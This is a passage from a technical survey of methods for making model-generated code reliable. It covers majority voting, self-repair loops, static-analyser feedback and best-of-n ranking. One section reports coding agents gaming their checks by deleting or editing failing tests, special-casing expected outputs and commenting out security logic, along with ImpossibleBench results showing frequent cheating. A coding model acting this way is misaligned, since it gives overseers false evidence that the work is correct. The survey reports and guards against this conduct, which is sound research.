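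Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with five agent products, 23 models and three programming languages. Of 69 programs, 48 passed the 200 tests. At least two of these failed together on 429 inputs, compared with 115 expected if failures were independent. In 121 pairs, both programs failed on exactly the same inputs, and 87 of those pairs came from different agent products. In the main shared fault, many programs computed the circle that passes through three points instead of the smallest circle that contains them.

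Voting still reduced the average number of failures per million inputs, from 387 for a single program to 131 for a majority vote across all 17,296 possible groups of three. Ron and colleagues call this the strongest evidence so far that the approach is useful. But one very bad program accounted for more than half of all the failures, failing on 10,469 inputs, while the other 47 programs averaged only about 173. The worst group of three failed on 419 inputs. Voting removed the mistakes that only the bad program made, but left most of the mistakes that programs shared.

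*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) was a broader study, testing twelve models on 224 contest problems. A majority vote of five programs raised the share that passed every test from 0.88 to 0.91. Five programs from the same model achieved 24% of the gain that independent failures would have given, and five from a mix of models achieved 44%. Failures coincided even more on edge cases, such as the largest input a problem allows.

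These figures somewhat overstate the danger to functional clustering. Nogueira and colleagues count a shared failure whenever two programs are wrong on the same input, even if their outputs differ. Functional clustering puts programs with different wrong outputs into different groups, which lowers the confidence and makes abstention more likely. On one problem, 34 faulty programs failed in 16 different patterns, although most had the same underlying cause, so they would not form one large group. The danger is greater with missile-launch programs, because each output is yes or no, so two programs that get the same item wrong give the same answer.

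Exam questions show more directly that models often give the same wrong answer. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models which failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A vote among 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, although at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models agreed more often when both were wrong, which suggests that voting may become less informative as models improve. For code, though, Nogueira and colleagues found that stronger models' failures overlapped less with those of other models. The results for code are probably the better guide here, also because a program can be wrong in many more ways than the answer to a multiple-choice question.

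### Attempts to make the errors differ

Mixing models is the simplest remedy, but the evidence is inconsistent. Mahmud, Duan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing LLM Code Generation with Ensembles*, report that voting across models did significantly better than using single models on HumanEval and LiveCodeBench. Nogueira and colleagues found no combination that beat their best single model. Vallecillos-Ruiz, Hort and Moonen (2025), in *Wisdom and Delusion of LLM Ensembles for Code Generation and Repair*, pooled programs from ten small open models and found that choosing the most typical program amplified common mistakes, which they call the "popularity trap". They measured similarity in the code's text, not its behaviour, so the result does not directly apply to functional clustering.

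A second model can be useful even if it doesn't raise the number of problems solved. Ravuri and Amarasinghe observed that the remaining hard mistakes usually came from one model settling on a flawed interpretation, while a mix of models tended to disagree and abstain. In the account example, suppose two models each write ten programs, and eight from the first and two from the second contain the mistake. The faulty group's share is then 0.5, below the threshold of 0.6.

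Rewording the task does much less. Nogueira and colleagues mixed a plain prompt, a request for step-by-step reasoning and a request for an unconventional solution, which raised the achieved share of the possible gain only from 42% to 44%. Dai, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Reducing Hallucinations in LLM-Generated Code via Semantic Triangulation*, argue that a paraphrase usually produces the same error in different words. In one of their examples, GPT-4o solved a contest problem correctly 7% of the time and made one particular mistake 23% of the time. A plain vote chooses the mistake. A threshold of 0.6 leads to abstention, which avoids the error but also discards the correct program.

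Their own method changes the task enough to require a different algorithm. In the simplest version, the model also writes a program for the inverse task, which recovers the input from the output. The software checks whether the two programs undo each other. Two wrong programs pass this check only if their errors match, which is less likely when the algorithms differ. In tests with three models, answers selected this way were 7% more reliable than those from the strongest alternative, a vote that requires a share of at least 0.5. The method could also pick out correct programs that made up only 7% of the samples. However, many tasks are hard to invert. The model also writes the changed task, so a misreading of the original may carry over.

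Tests can help if somebody who knows what the program is for writes them independently. If the model that wrote the program also writes the tests, they may repeat its misunderstanding or be too weak to expose it. For the contest problem above, Dai and colleagues had GPT-4o write a formal condition that any correct output should meet. In 73% of attempts, the condition accepted both the correct program and the common mistake. In the account example, a single test with a newly opened account would expose all 16 faulty programs if somebody thought to write it.

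### Why voting does not suit commands

A function that takes data and returns a result can safely run a hundred times in a sandbox, and software can check whether the results match. But a command that deletes files or sends an email acts through side effects and often prints nothing, so twenty commands that each delete a different directory could all produce the same empty output.

To vote on such commands, software would have to run each one in its own copy of the system and compare the copies afterwards. Timestamps and random identifiers would make equivalent results look different, and the copies could not reproduce effects outside the system, such as a person receiving an email. Functional clustering also needs n + m model calls for each decision, and an agent may run hundreds of commands in a session. Ron and colleagues caution that their results may not extend to long-running services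 that keep data between requests.

A developer can sometimes separate the calculation from the side effect. Each of 20 versions of a function returns a list of accounts to delete, and a short fixed script then deletes the accounts on the list that wins the vote. This would catch a version that gets a date comparison wrong, but it would not help when 16 of the programs make the same mistake and list the accounts of customers who joined yesterday as unused.

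## Retrying with test results against starting afresh

A test with a known correct answer can expose a mistake that voting misses, and the software can then have the model try again. In self-repair, the model sees its failed program, usually with the test result, and revises it. In resampling, the model gets the original request again and writes a new program without seeing the failed one. Resampling works better for small models, even though self-repair uses more information. Neither method helps with a wrong program that passes its tests.

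### The self-repair loop

In this loop, the software runs the model's program against some tests in a sandbox and returns the program if it passes them all. Otherwise, the software records what went wrong, which may be a compiler message, a crash report or an input for which the program gave the wrong output. It then gives the model a new prompt containing the task description, the failed program and this record, and the model writes a revised program. The loop repeats until a program passes or the software reaches a limit on attempts.

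Suppose the function for overdue invoices wrongly includes those exactly 30 days overdue, and a test contains one such invoice. The function returns it, but the expected output is an empty list. The new prompt contains both outputs, and the model only has to change >= to >.

Any retry loop looks good next to a single attempt, because the model gets another chance. A comparison can show whether the test results themselves help only if every method gets the same number of model calls or tokens.

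Olausson, Inala and colleagues (2023) made this comparison in *Is Self-Repair a Silver Bullet for Code Generation?*, using GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Code Llama on HumanEval and APPS, a harder collection of contest and interview problems. Each run started with several independent programs. For every program that failed, a model explained the fault in words, and the same model or a different one used the explanation to write a repair. They compared the results with those from the same total number of fresh programs, counting both initial and repaired programs.

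GPT-4 did up to 8% better with self-repair than with resampling on APPS, but the gain depended on starting from many different programs rather than repeatedly repairing a few. Ten initial programs with one repair each solved 1.05 times as many problems as 20 fresh programs. Two initial programs with ten repairs each solved 0.97 times as many as 22 fresh ones.

Olausson and colleagues suspected that the explanations were the weak point. When a stronger model wrote them, the weaker model's repairs beat resampling at every budget. This comparison somewhat favours repair, since the stronger model could have written the program itself. The researchers also had 16 programmers explain the faults in 40 programs that GPT-4 had got wrong. GPT-4's repairs passed the tests 33.3% of the time with its own explanations and 52.6% of the time with the programmers'. Of 80 explanations from each side, 32 of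 GPT-4's and 7 of the programmers' were clearly inaccurate. The programmers sometimes said they were unsure, which GPT-4 never did.

### How a failed program can hold a model back

Those models are long out of date. Two studies from 2026 repeated the comparison with newer ones and seem to contradict each other.

Verma (2026), in *Try Again, Don't Look Back*, tested three small open coding models from the Qwen2.5-Coder family, with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters, on 378 short Python tasks. Each model got up to eight retries per task under four conditions. In the resampling condition, the prompt contained only the original request. The placebo condition added the failed program and a notice that it was incorrect, without any details. The other two conditions also included the real test output, and one of them required the model to diagnose the fault in prose before rewriting the program.

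| What the model saw after a failure | 1.5B | 3B | 7B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No retry | 56.6% | 59.8% | 70.9% |
| Original request only (resampling) | 74.9% | 77.8% | 82.0% |
| Failed program and a bare notice (placebo) | 68.8% | 70.9% | 80.2% |
| Failed program and real test output | 68.8% | 73.5% | 81.0% |
| The same, with a written diagnosis | 68.8% | 74.3% | 82.8% |

For the smallest model, retrying with real test output seems to add 12.2 points over no retry, but it scores 6.1 points lower than resampling. For the 7B model, the differences between the conditions are not significant. Real test output did not do significantly better than the bare notice at any size, although with 378 tasks a benefit of two or three points could easily have gone unnoticed.

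Verma attributes the loss to anchoring, in which a model that sees its failed program tends to make small edits to it when it needs a different approach. When the models saw their failed program, 33% to 68% of retries were nearly identical to the previous attempt, compared with 2% to 14% under resampling.

Longer prompts alone don't explain the result, because adding solved examples from other tasks had no measurable effect. The loss also appeared in DeepSeek-Coder, a model family from another company, and it was larger for models with worse first attempts, whose failed programs are less often worth editing. A DeepSeek model that solved 20% of the tasks on its first attempt lost 13.8 points when the prompt included its failed program with the bare notice, while the 7B Qwen model, which first solved 71%, lost 1.9 points.

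### Why stronger models give a different result

In *How Many Tries Does It Take?*, Arimbur (2026) gave seven larger models up to five attempts each. Self-repair improved all of them, by 4.9 to 17.1 points on HumanEval and by 16 to 30 points on MBPP, another collection of short Python exercises. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the largest gain on HumanEval partly because its first answers included reasoning text, which sometimes prevented the software from extracting the code, so not all of the improvement came from debugging.

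Arimbur also compared self-repair with resampling for four of the models on HumanEval.

| Model | Self-repair | Resampling | Tokens, self-repair | Tokens, resampling |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 76.8% | 79.9% | 195,000 | 219,000 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 89.6% | 86.0% | 155,000 | 255,000 |
| Qwen3 32B | 92.7% | 92.7% | 102,000 | 223,000 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 93.3% | 90.9% | 112,000 | 231,000 |

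The success rates fit Verma's results fairly well. The weakest model did better with resampling, and the stronger ones did as well or better with self-repair. The advantage is small, though, at four problems out of 164 for Llama 3.3 70B.

The comparison also mixes the effect of the error messages with that of temperature, a setting that controls how much randomness goes into choosing each token. At temperature 0, the model takes the most probable token. Arimbur used 0 for self-repair and 0.8 for resampling, and acknowledges that this makes it impossible to isolate the effect of the error messages. Verma used 0.8 for every kind of retry.

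Self-repair probably saved tokens because of when each method stopped. Arimbur's self-repair loop ended as soon as a program passed, while resampling apparently drew all five programs for every problem. For Llama 3.3 70B, that means 236 model calls with self-repair and 820 with resampling. Each resampling call used about 280 tokens, compared with about 475 for a self-repair call, which has a longer prompt. If resampling had also stopped at the first success, it would have needed roughly 250 calls and 70,000 tokens, compared with the 112,000 tokens that self-repair used. Verma stopped every method at the first success, and resampling produced the fewest tokens at all three sizes.

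So the choice depends mainly on the model. A small model should start afresh, while a strong one can reasonably try a repair first. Neither study included the strongest models of 2026, and error messages may well be more useful to them.

### Which errors retrying removes

*LLMLOOP* (Ravi, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for Java that runs five feedback loops in a row. The first returns compiler errors to the model until the program compiles. The second returns failures of the tests supplied with the task, and the third returns warnings from a static analyser. In the fourth, the model or a separate tool writes additional tests, and the model fixes whatever fails. The fifth improves these new tests by making small deliberate changes to the program. If a change makes no test fail, the model has to write better tests.

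With GPT-4o mini on 164 problems, the share solved in one run rose from 71.65% to 80.85%. This result is more trustworthy than most because the final programs were scored on hidden tests, which were not available to the model or the loops. Just over half of the gain came from the compiler loop and about a third from the supplied tests. The static analyser added 0.06 points. A program that doesn't compile can't damage anything, so most of the gain came from fixing errors that were already harmless.

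Over ten runs, LLMLOOP solved 90.24% of problems at least once, compared with 76.22% for the baseline without the loops. The budgets weren't equal, because a baseline run made one model call and an LLMLOOP run could make many. LLMLOOP also starts at temperature 0 by default and raises it when errors persist, so if the baseline used the default setting, its ten programs would have varied little. That would explain why ten baseline attempts solved only 4.6 percentage points more problems than one.

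*Feedback Loops and Code Perturbations in LLM-based Software Engineering* (Weiss, Hecking-Harbusch and colleagues, 2025) used a stricter check. Its system translates programs from C into Rust, a language that prevents many memory errors. The system first compiles the Rust code, then runs both versions on many generated inputs and looks for any difference in behaviour, a technique called differential fuzzing. The C program supplies the expected outputs. If the versions differ, the system gives the model the input that exposed the difference, and the model tries again.

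The benchmark had 50 C files, 30 of them from a car-parts manufacturer's internal code. With GPT-4o mini and five runs per file, the system translated 69% of the files without feedback, 78% after one round of feedback and 79% after four. Weiss and colleagues conclude that after the first round, starting a new run often makes more sense than giving more feedback. Two newer reasoning models also gained most from the first round.

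Differential fuzzing covers far more inputs than a handful of written tests, but Weiss and colleagues say that passing it doesn't prove the two programs are equivalent. It also can't find faults in the original program, since a faithful translation reproduces them.

Some kinds of error are easier to repair than others. In Arimbur's HumanEval tests, the models repaired about 77% of errors caused by undefined names and 66% of syntax errors, but only 45% of programs that ran but gave a wrong answer. Zhang and Kothari (2026), in *Unlocking LLM Code Correction with Iterative Feedback Loops*, found a similar pattern on 32 hard problems from the programming site LeetCode. A retry helped about 35% of the time after a wrong answer and about 20% of the time after a program ran too slowly. These two kinds of error made up 95% of all failures. Zhang and Kothari counted an error as fixed if the next program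 passed more test cases than the last, so these figures include programs that were still wrong.

The two reasoning models in Zhang and Kothari's study kept improving over ten attempts, while the other two often levelled off after one or two. The study had no comparison with resampling, so some of the improvement may come from having more attempts.

One of their examples shows that a faulty program can look almost correct. OpenAI's o4-mini wrote a program to find the cheapest way of making all the numbers in a list equal. The program tried a few candidate values. It passed 98.3% of the test cases but returned 122 in a case where the answer was 118. The model added more candidates after each of two failures, and the third version passed every test. With a slightly weaker set of tests, the first version would have passed too, and the model would not have retried.

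### Finding faults without outside evidence

In *Helping LLMs improve code generation using feedback from testing and static analysis*, Dolcetti, Arceri and colleagues (2026) tested whether four open models from 2024 could tell if their own programs needed repair just by reading them. They collected 356 C programs that the models had written, of which 201 passed all their tests, and asked each model whether each program was correct.

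One model approved almost every program, and another rejected almost all of them. Llama 3 70B was the most accurate, with 64% to 67% of its verdicts correct, depending on which model had written the code. Approving every program would have been correct 56% of the time. Llama's scores imply that it approved about 95 of the 155 faulty programs, a miss rate of roughly 61%. None of the models consistently preferred its own code, so the failure seems to come from poor understanding rather than favouritism.

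The same models did much better when they received evidence. Dolcetti and colleagues gave them the 155 faulty programs with one failed test at a time, for up to six rounds. Llama 3 70B repaired 59% of the programs, and the other three repaired 41%, 33% and 13%. The best two models removed 89% of the reported faults when given reports from a static analyser. A failed test shows the model that something is wrong and gives an example, which it could rarely work out by reading the code.

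These repair rates may be too high because each task had only about three tests, and the tests that guided the repair also judged the result. Dolcetti and colleagues noticed that some repairs kept adding code for particular cases without finding a general solution. The study also had no resampling condition, so some of the success may come from the extra attempts. Since all four models are old, newer ones may be considerably better at judging code.

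### What retrying does when tests are imperfect

A loop stops at the first program that passes, so its reliability depends on how often wrong programs pass. Let p be the probability that a program is right, and let e be the probability that a wrong program passes the tests, which is the tests' miss rate. Assume also that right programs always pass. Each attempt then has three possible outcomes. The loop accepts a right program with probability p, accepts a wrong one with probability (1 − p)e, and otherwise tries again. Among accepted programs, the share that are wrong is

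(1 − p)e / (p + (1 − p)e)

The number of retries does not appear in this formula. After a rejection, the next attempt has the same odds as the last, so further attempts add right and wrong programs to the accepted set in the same proportion. If e is 0.1, about 6% of accepted programs are wrong when p is 0.6, and about 66% when p is 0.05. The table shows the results for a single task under different retry limits.

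| Chance that a program is right (p) | Attempts allowed | Right program returned | Wrong program returned | Nothing returned |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.6 | 1 | 60.0% | 4.0% | 36.0% |
| 0.6 | 5 | 93.2% | 6.2% | 0.6% |
| 0.05 | 1 | 5.0% | 9.5% | 85.5% |
| 0.05 | 5 | 18.7% | 35.6% | 45.7% |
| 0.05 | no limit | 34.5% | 65.5% | 0% |

Retrying is clearly worthwhile on the easy task, but on the hard one it mostly replaces a visible failure with a wrong program that has passed its tests.

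When tasks vary in difficulty, the share of accepted programs that are wrong does grow with the number of retries. Take 100 tasks, half with p = 0.6 and half with p = 0.05. After one attempt at each, the loop has accepted about 39 programs, and 17% of them are wrong. With no limit on retries, it accepts 100, and 36% are wrong, because nearly all the additional wrong programs come from the hard tasks.

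*The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024), by Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, makes the same basic point. Resampling lets a model keep writing programs until one is correct, but there is usually no easy way to guarantee that the accepted program is right, because unit tests and model judges sometimes accept wrong ones. In the hard task above, 50 attempts contain at least one right program 92% of the time (a pass@50 of 0.92), but the first program to pass the tests is right only about a third of the time.

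The formula describes resampling well, because each attempt is a new draw from the same distribution. Self-repair changes both numbers from one attempt to the next. The error message may raise p, which is its purpose, but it also shows the model what the test expects, so a wrong program may become more likely to pass. Resampling carries less of this risk because the model never sees the test result. In the studies by Olausson, Verma, Arimbur, Dolcetti, and Zhang and Kothari, the same tests supplied the feedback and the final verdict, so their figures can't show whether self-repair made wrong programs more likely to pass.

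Retrying can even make severe errors more common, because the tests may miss them at a rate far above the overall e. Suppose that 60% of a model's programs for a task are right, 38% fail visibly, and 2% return the right answer but also delete records that no test inspects. With one attempt, the chance of ending up with a program that deletes records is 2%. If the loop retries until a program passes, it rejects all the visible failures, and the chance rises by about 60%, to 2 in 62, or 3.2%. Only a test that checks the records would lower it.

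### Passing the tests without solving the task

A self-repair loop ends when the tests pass, whatever made them pass. If an agent can edit the project's files, it can delete a failing test or change the expected result. It can also special-case the test, for example by making the program return 118 for the one list where the test expects 118. Commenting out security logic, as in Al Hasan and Biswas's example, can be more dangerous than the failure it hides.

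In the fourth loop of LLMLOOP, the model may change the program, the test or both when a model-written test fails. This is reasonable in principle, because such tests are often wrong. But if the model changes a correct test to fit a faulty program, the test will no longer catch the fault and will fail if the fault is later corrected.

*ImpossibleBench* (2025) measures how readily models exploit tests, using coding tasks altered so that they have no honest solution. For instance, a test may require a result that contradicts the task description. A model whose program passes must therefore have cheated, so nobody has to judge its intentions. Frontier models cheated frequently, and stronger models generally cheated more.

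They may cheat less often in ordinary work, where an honest solution usually exists. In *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases*, most agents never presented a shortcut as finished work. The risk is probably highest when a task is too hard for the model or a test is wrong, and in those cases a retry loop without a limit keeps running.

Making the tests read-only prevents the agent from editing them. The software can also restore the original test files before each run, in case the agent got around the restriction. Neither measure stops special-casing, since the agent can still read the tests or learn the expected outputs from error messages.

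Hidden tests catch most special-casing, because a program that recognizes three known inputs will usually fail on a fourth. But the software can't use the hidden tests to decide when to retry. If it retries until a program passes them, it will accept more programs that pass by luck. Where a trusted older program exists, as in the C-to-Rust system, newly generated inputs have a similar effect to hidden tests, since the model can't list them in advance.

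Capping the number of attempts gives up little of the gain. In Arimbur's tests, two rounds of self-repair gave 76% to 95% of the gain from four rounds, and in the C-to-Rust system nearly all of the gain came from the first round. When the loop reaches the cap, it should return no program and report the failure, because a passing program is most likely to be wrong on the tasks that are still unsolved.

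The cap matters even more when an agent retries commands on a real system. A program in a sandbox can start again from a clean copy, but a command that fails halfway on a real system may already have deleted or changed something, and the next attempt starts from whatever is left.

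## Static-analysis rules as feedback, and a comparison at equal cost

A static analyser examines the code itself, so it can flag a security hole that the tests in a retry loop miss. Software can then return the finding to the model as feedback. Models are good at changing the code so that the analyser no longer flags it, but the code often doesn't become safer. Generating several programs and keeping the one with the fewest findings seems to work about as well as giving feedback.

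### One rule, from pattern to rewrite

Suppose a web application lets staff delete an old export by typing the name of its folder, and the model writes this line of Python:

```python
subprocess.run("rm -r exports/" + name, shell=True)
```

The line joins the typed name to a deletion command and passes the result to a shell, which treats a space as the start of a new argument. If somebody types "march final", the shell deletes the folder exports/march and anything called "final" in the current directory, but not the intended folder. An attacker could do more damage by typing a semicolon followed by another command, which is why security researchers call this weakness command injection.

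Semgrep, a widely used analyser, has a rule for this called subprocess-shell-true. Its pattern is a call to Python's subprocess library with the argument shell=True. When a line matches, Semgrep reports an alert with the line number, the rule's name, a severity label (here ERROR) and a message about the danger. The feedback software copies the alert into the prompt, perhaps with a suggestion to pass the command as a list. A good rewrite is:

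```python
subprocess.run(["rm", "-r", "exports/" + name])
```

This version bypasses the shell, so "march final" reaches the deletion program as a single name, and the rule no longer matches. But both versions delete the whole exports folder if the name is empty. The rule checks how the program passes the command, not what the command deletes.

The rule also does not check where the name comes from, so it raises the same alert even if the name always comes from a fixed list inside the program, which would make the original line harmless. Analysers such as CodeQL can trace data from its source to where the program uses it, but they take longer to run.

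### Rules that act on each token

The strictest way to apply a rule is constrained decoding, which excludes forbidden tokens before each draw, as a grammar filter does. *Type-Constrained Code Generation with Language Models* (2025) extends the idea to types, the kinds of value that a program handles. If a function expects a number, the software excludes any continuation that could only give it text. This requires a completion engine, which works out which tokens can still turn an unfinished program into a correctly typed one. Developers currently have to build this engine by hand for each programming language.

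Compiler errors are common enough to make this worthwhile for some tasks. *Type-Constrained Code Generation with Language Models* cites one study in which 44.3% of GPT-4's code translations failed to compile, and another in which about 25% of OpenAI o1's translations from C to Rust failed. Larger models in the Gemma family made fewer such errors, so the benefit probably shrinks as models improve.

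Every program the method finishes is valid, but a considerable number never get finished. When the filter rejects the token a model would have chosen, the model sometimes can't recover and repeats itself until it reaches the token or time limit. That failure is easy to notice, but so are the compiler errors that the filter prevents. The filter would allow both versions of the deletion line, since both have correct types.

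Researchers have also tried constraints aimed at security. *Beyond Passing Tests* (Kadam, 2026) describes a method that derives constraints for each task from the weakness the task is likely to trigger. The method lowered Llama 3 8B's pass@1 from 82.20% to 72.21%, and an independent study found indentation faults in most of the programs it produced with two other models. Constrained decoding also needs the model's next-token probabilities, which companies that sell access to models often don't provide.

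Running the analyser after the model has finished works with any model. LLMLOOP's third loop did this, and each round of findings required another model call.

### Interrupting the model at a flagged line

Lunghi, Djire and colleagues (2026), in *Static Analysis Guidance for Secure LLM Code Generation*, tested a method they call Steering, which lies between these two. Each time the model completes a line, the software runs Semgrep with 225 security rules on the program so far. If a rule matches, it stops the model, deletes the flagged line and everything after it, and adds the rule's name, its message and a recommended fix to the end of the user's request. GPT-5.2 had written a recommended fix for each rule in advance. The prompt also includes an instruction to follow the recommendation only if it does not conflict with the task. The model then continues from where the deleted line began.

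If the same alert comes back, the software deletes the whole program, because an earlier choice may have caused the alert. For example, a model that has imported a library tends to use it. After five rollbacks, the model finishes the program with the analyser switched off, so Steering never blocks an insecure program outright.

Steering used 0.9 to 1.7 times as many output tokens as generating a single program unguided, while methods that revise finished programs used up to 24.1 times as many. But with the fastest model, steering took 3.4 to 9.6 times as long as unguided generation, mainly because Semgrep ran after every line.

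The study covered two models from the older Qwen2.5 family, with 14 and 72 billion parameters, and the newer and larger DeepSeek-V4.1-flash. The three benchmarks differ in how well alerts match real faults. RiskyPy has 73 tasks, chosen because analysers flag typical solutions to them. SecEvalPlus has 140 tasks, many with weaknesses that have no recognizable pattern. The study used 84 tasks from BaxBench, which involve writing the server side of a web application.

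Lunghi and colleagues graded programs using security tests for SecEvalPlus, real attacks for BaxBench and a language model as judge for RiskyPy, to avoid grading them with the same analyser that had guided them. The judge is the least reliable of these methods, though human experts did no better. Two engineers labelled 50 programs as secure or insecure and agreed on only 33.

Steering helped DeepSeek on RiskyPy, where the share of programs that both worked and were secure rose from 52.5% to 64.4%. The share judged secure rose by 23 points, but the share that worked fell from 96.3% to 82.2%. A control in which DeepSeek criticized and revised its own code without an analyser reached 63.5%, though it used about eleven times as many tokens as Steering. No method significantly improved results on SecEvalPlus, and on BaxBench Steering lowered DeepSeek's share of working, secure programs from 38.9%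 to 28.6%. Neither Qwen model improved significantly on any benchmark.

Part of the reason is that the alerts contained little information. The table shows how well Semgrep and a second analyser, Bandit, separated secure from insecure programs among the working ones that DeepSeek wrote without guidance. The miss rates come from the study, and the false alarm rates follow from its other figures.

| Benchmark | Miss rate | False alarm rate |
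| --- | --- | --- |
| SecEvalPlus | 96% | 2% |
| BaxBench | 68% | 36% |
| RiskyPy | 6% | 86% |

On RiskyPy the analysers flagged 94% of the insecure programs, but also 86% of the secure ones. RiskyPy exaggerates the number of false alarms because its makers selected tasks that trigger alerts. On BaxBench the analysers flagged secure applications slightly more often than applications that an attack could break into. The insecure programs they missed on SecEvalPlus are more worrying than the false alarms, because the model gets no alert to respond to. Even if it had fixed every flagged program perfectly, about 96% of the insecure ones would have stayed insecure.

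### Which rules helped

Only 11 of the 225 rules interrupted generation, and only six did so ten or more times with any one model. Lunghi and colleagues count a case as solved if an insecure program became secure and still worked, and as broken if a working program stopped working.

The outcome depended mostly on how much code the fix had to change. One rule asks for a simple substitution, replacing Python's standard XML reader with a hardened one. DeepSeek solved 30 of 99 of these cases and broke 2. Another rule flags eval, a function that runs text as code, and removing eval usually means reorganizing the code around it. DeepSeek solved 21 of 33 cases and broke none, while the larger Qwen model solved 2 of 63 and broke 23. The smaller Qwen model did about as badly, so size alone doesn't explain the difference. DeepSeek is also newer and comes from another company, and the study can't separate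 these factors.

The shell rule did more harm than good with all three models. Across 111 cases it solved 5 and broke 13, and in most of the others it had no useful effect. The deletion line is easy to rewrite, but a command that chains several programs relies on the shell and takes more work to replace.

The severity label did not seem to predict whether an interruption would help. Of the six common rules, only the XML rule and the shell rule are labeled ERROR, and they had opposite results. DeepSeek's largest gain came from the rule against eval, which is only a WARNING. Six rules are too few to settle the matter, but the label describes how serious a pattern is in general, and there is no obvious reason it should indicate how hard the pattern is to remove from a particular program. Sending the model only the findings marked most severe may therefore be a poor strategy.

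### A false alarm that disabled working servers

A server that listens on the network address 127.0.0.1, the loopback address, accepts connections only from the machine it runs on, while one that listens on 0.0.0.0 also accepts them from other machines. The Semgrep rule avoid_app_run_with_bad_host flags 0.0.0.0 because a developer who uses it may accidentally expose the server to a whole network.

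In BaxBench, however, each application runs in a container, an isolated environment with its own network. The task description requires 0.0.0.0 so that the server can receive requests from outside the container. The alert is therefore a false alarm, and a model that acts on it typically makes the server unreachable to its intended users.

The rule fired in 83 cases where the unguided program had worked. The models removed the required address in 79 of them, despite the prompt's instruction to put the task first, and two of the three models never kept the address. Lunghi and colleagues call this overcompliance.

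By the study's labels, Steering broke working code in 38 of the 187 cases where this rule fired, or 15.9% to 25.9% depending on the model. The true number is probably higher, because the researchers gave each case the first label that applied, and "did nothing" comes before "broke" in their list. "Did nothing" includes every case where the unguided program was already secure, so a secure server that stopped working seems to get that label. Over three runs, the number of working BaxBench applications from DeepSeek fell by 45, from 166 to 121, but only 18 cases under this rule are labeled "broke".

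A server that nobody can reach also looks safer. Attacks succeeded against 32.1% of DeepSeek's applications without guidance and 22.2% with Steering, at least partly because some attacks could no longer connect. With FDSP, a loop that returns Bandit's findings on the finished program, the share of DeepSeek's applications that worked fell even further, from 65.9% to 2.4%, again because the model rewrote the address.

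Developers who see too many false alarms start to ignore them, which leaves their code intact, whereas the models usually obeyed them. One exception was a rule against fetching web addresses that a user supplies, which many of the tasks asked for. Under that rule, DeepSeek kept the flagged behaviour in 53.4% of cases. Lunghi and colleagues conclude that software should filter out alerts that contradict the task before the model sees them, because telling the model to disregard them was not enough. They also suggest, but have not tested, letting the model contest an alert by citing the task description.

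### Best-of-n with an analyser as the ranker

Kadam reviewed 628 studies of techniques for improving the readability, speed or security of model-written code. Only 70 of them measured any of these qualities other than the one the technique was meant to improve, and few of the 628 gave the baseline as many model calls as the new technique. Kadam then compared analyser loops with other methods at an equal number of calls.

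The review's only author, Kadam, works at Cerby, the company that paid for it. Claude Opus 5.5 screened the titles and abstracts, judged most of the full texts and extracted the data, and Kadam reviewed its decisions. A colleague who checked a random sample agreed with the model on 80.1% of full-text decisions and on 79.1% of its judgments about whether a technique had helped or harmed. These disagreements matter for the counts of studies but don't affect the new experiments, although Opus 5.5 was also tested and judged readability in those experiments.

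The main experiment ran ten techniques on four models: Opus 5.5, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and two versions of Google's Gemma 4. Each technique was allowed 1, 4, 8 or 16 calls per task, including calls to a critic or reviewer. The limit applied to calls rather than tokens, and the loops often stopped early, so the techniques used only roughly equal amounts of compute.

The baseline was best-of-n with an analyser-weighted ranker. The software samples n programs from the model, discards those that fail the example tests given in the task, and keeps the one with the lowest weighted count of findings from three analysers. The software does not show the model these findings. For example, if one of four programs fails an example test and the others have weighted counts of 5, 2 and 3, the software returns the program with a count of 2.

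The analyser loop gave the model the same findings, up to three per round, starting with security findings. It kept a revision only if the example tests passed and the number of findings fell. The table shows the results for the larger Gemma model. The first column is for a single program, and the other two are for a budget of four calls.

| Measure | One program | Best of four | Analyser loop |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
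| Programs with a security finding | 44.8% | 35.6% | 15.4% |
| Working and secure, judged by tests (CWEval) | 49.5% | 55.4% | 56.3% |
| Working and resistant to attacks (BaxBench) | 33.0% | 40.1% | 38.4% |
| Readability from 1 to 5, judged by a model | 3.74 | 4.48 | 3.94 |
| Correct on HumanEval+ | 96.1% | 94.0% | 86.1% |
| Correct on new programming contests | 27.7% | 29.1% | 28.5% |

The loop clearly wins in the first row, which comes from a tool that takes in reports from the same analysers. In the next two rows, which rely on tests and attacks, the loop and best-of-four differ by an amount within the margin of error. Both did better than a single program on BaxBench, so some of the improvement was real, but it didn't require feedback.

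The pattern is much the same for the other three models. At four calls, the share of programs with a security finding was 17 to 22 percentage points lower with the loop than with best-of-n. On four measures that don't use the analysers, the loop beat best-of-n in only one of 16 combinations of model and measure, and its code scored lower on readability for every model.

Five other techniques, including planning before coding, self-criticism and using a second model as reviewer, also did not consistently outperform best-of-n. Another of the five, simply asking for high-quality code, increased maintainability issues by 4.0 to 7.1 per thousand lines across all four models when used with a single call.

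A second experiment used the larger Gemma model to test 66 published techniques, chosen because they were widely cited or reported large gains. By point estimate, 51 improved their target compared with a single program. But only one beat best-of-n on its main target by more than the margin of error, and 22 did significantly worse. Chance alone would produce about two such wins in 66 comparisons. Many of the techniques might do better on another model, and Kadam had to rebuild those that had no public code. Even so, the result suggests that much of the benefit these papers attribute to their techniques comes from making more model calls.

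### The loss of correctness

The analyser loop also made some programs wrong. With the larger Gemma model, it scored 9.94 points lower than a single program on HumanEval+, the version of HumanEval with the added tests. It scored 6.17 points lower with Opus 5.5 and 5.05 points lower with the smaller Gemma. Only gpt-oss-120b, the weakest of the four models on this benchmark, scored higher with the loop.

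The loss did not appear on programming contests held after July 1, 2026, which none of the models could have seen in training. On those contests, no technique differed significantly from a single program for any model. The margin of error was about six points, so a smaller loss could have gone unnoticed, but a loss of 9.94 points would have been detected.

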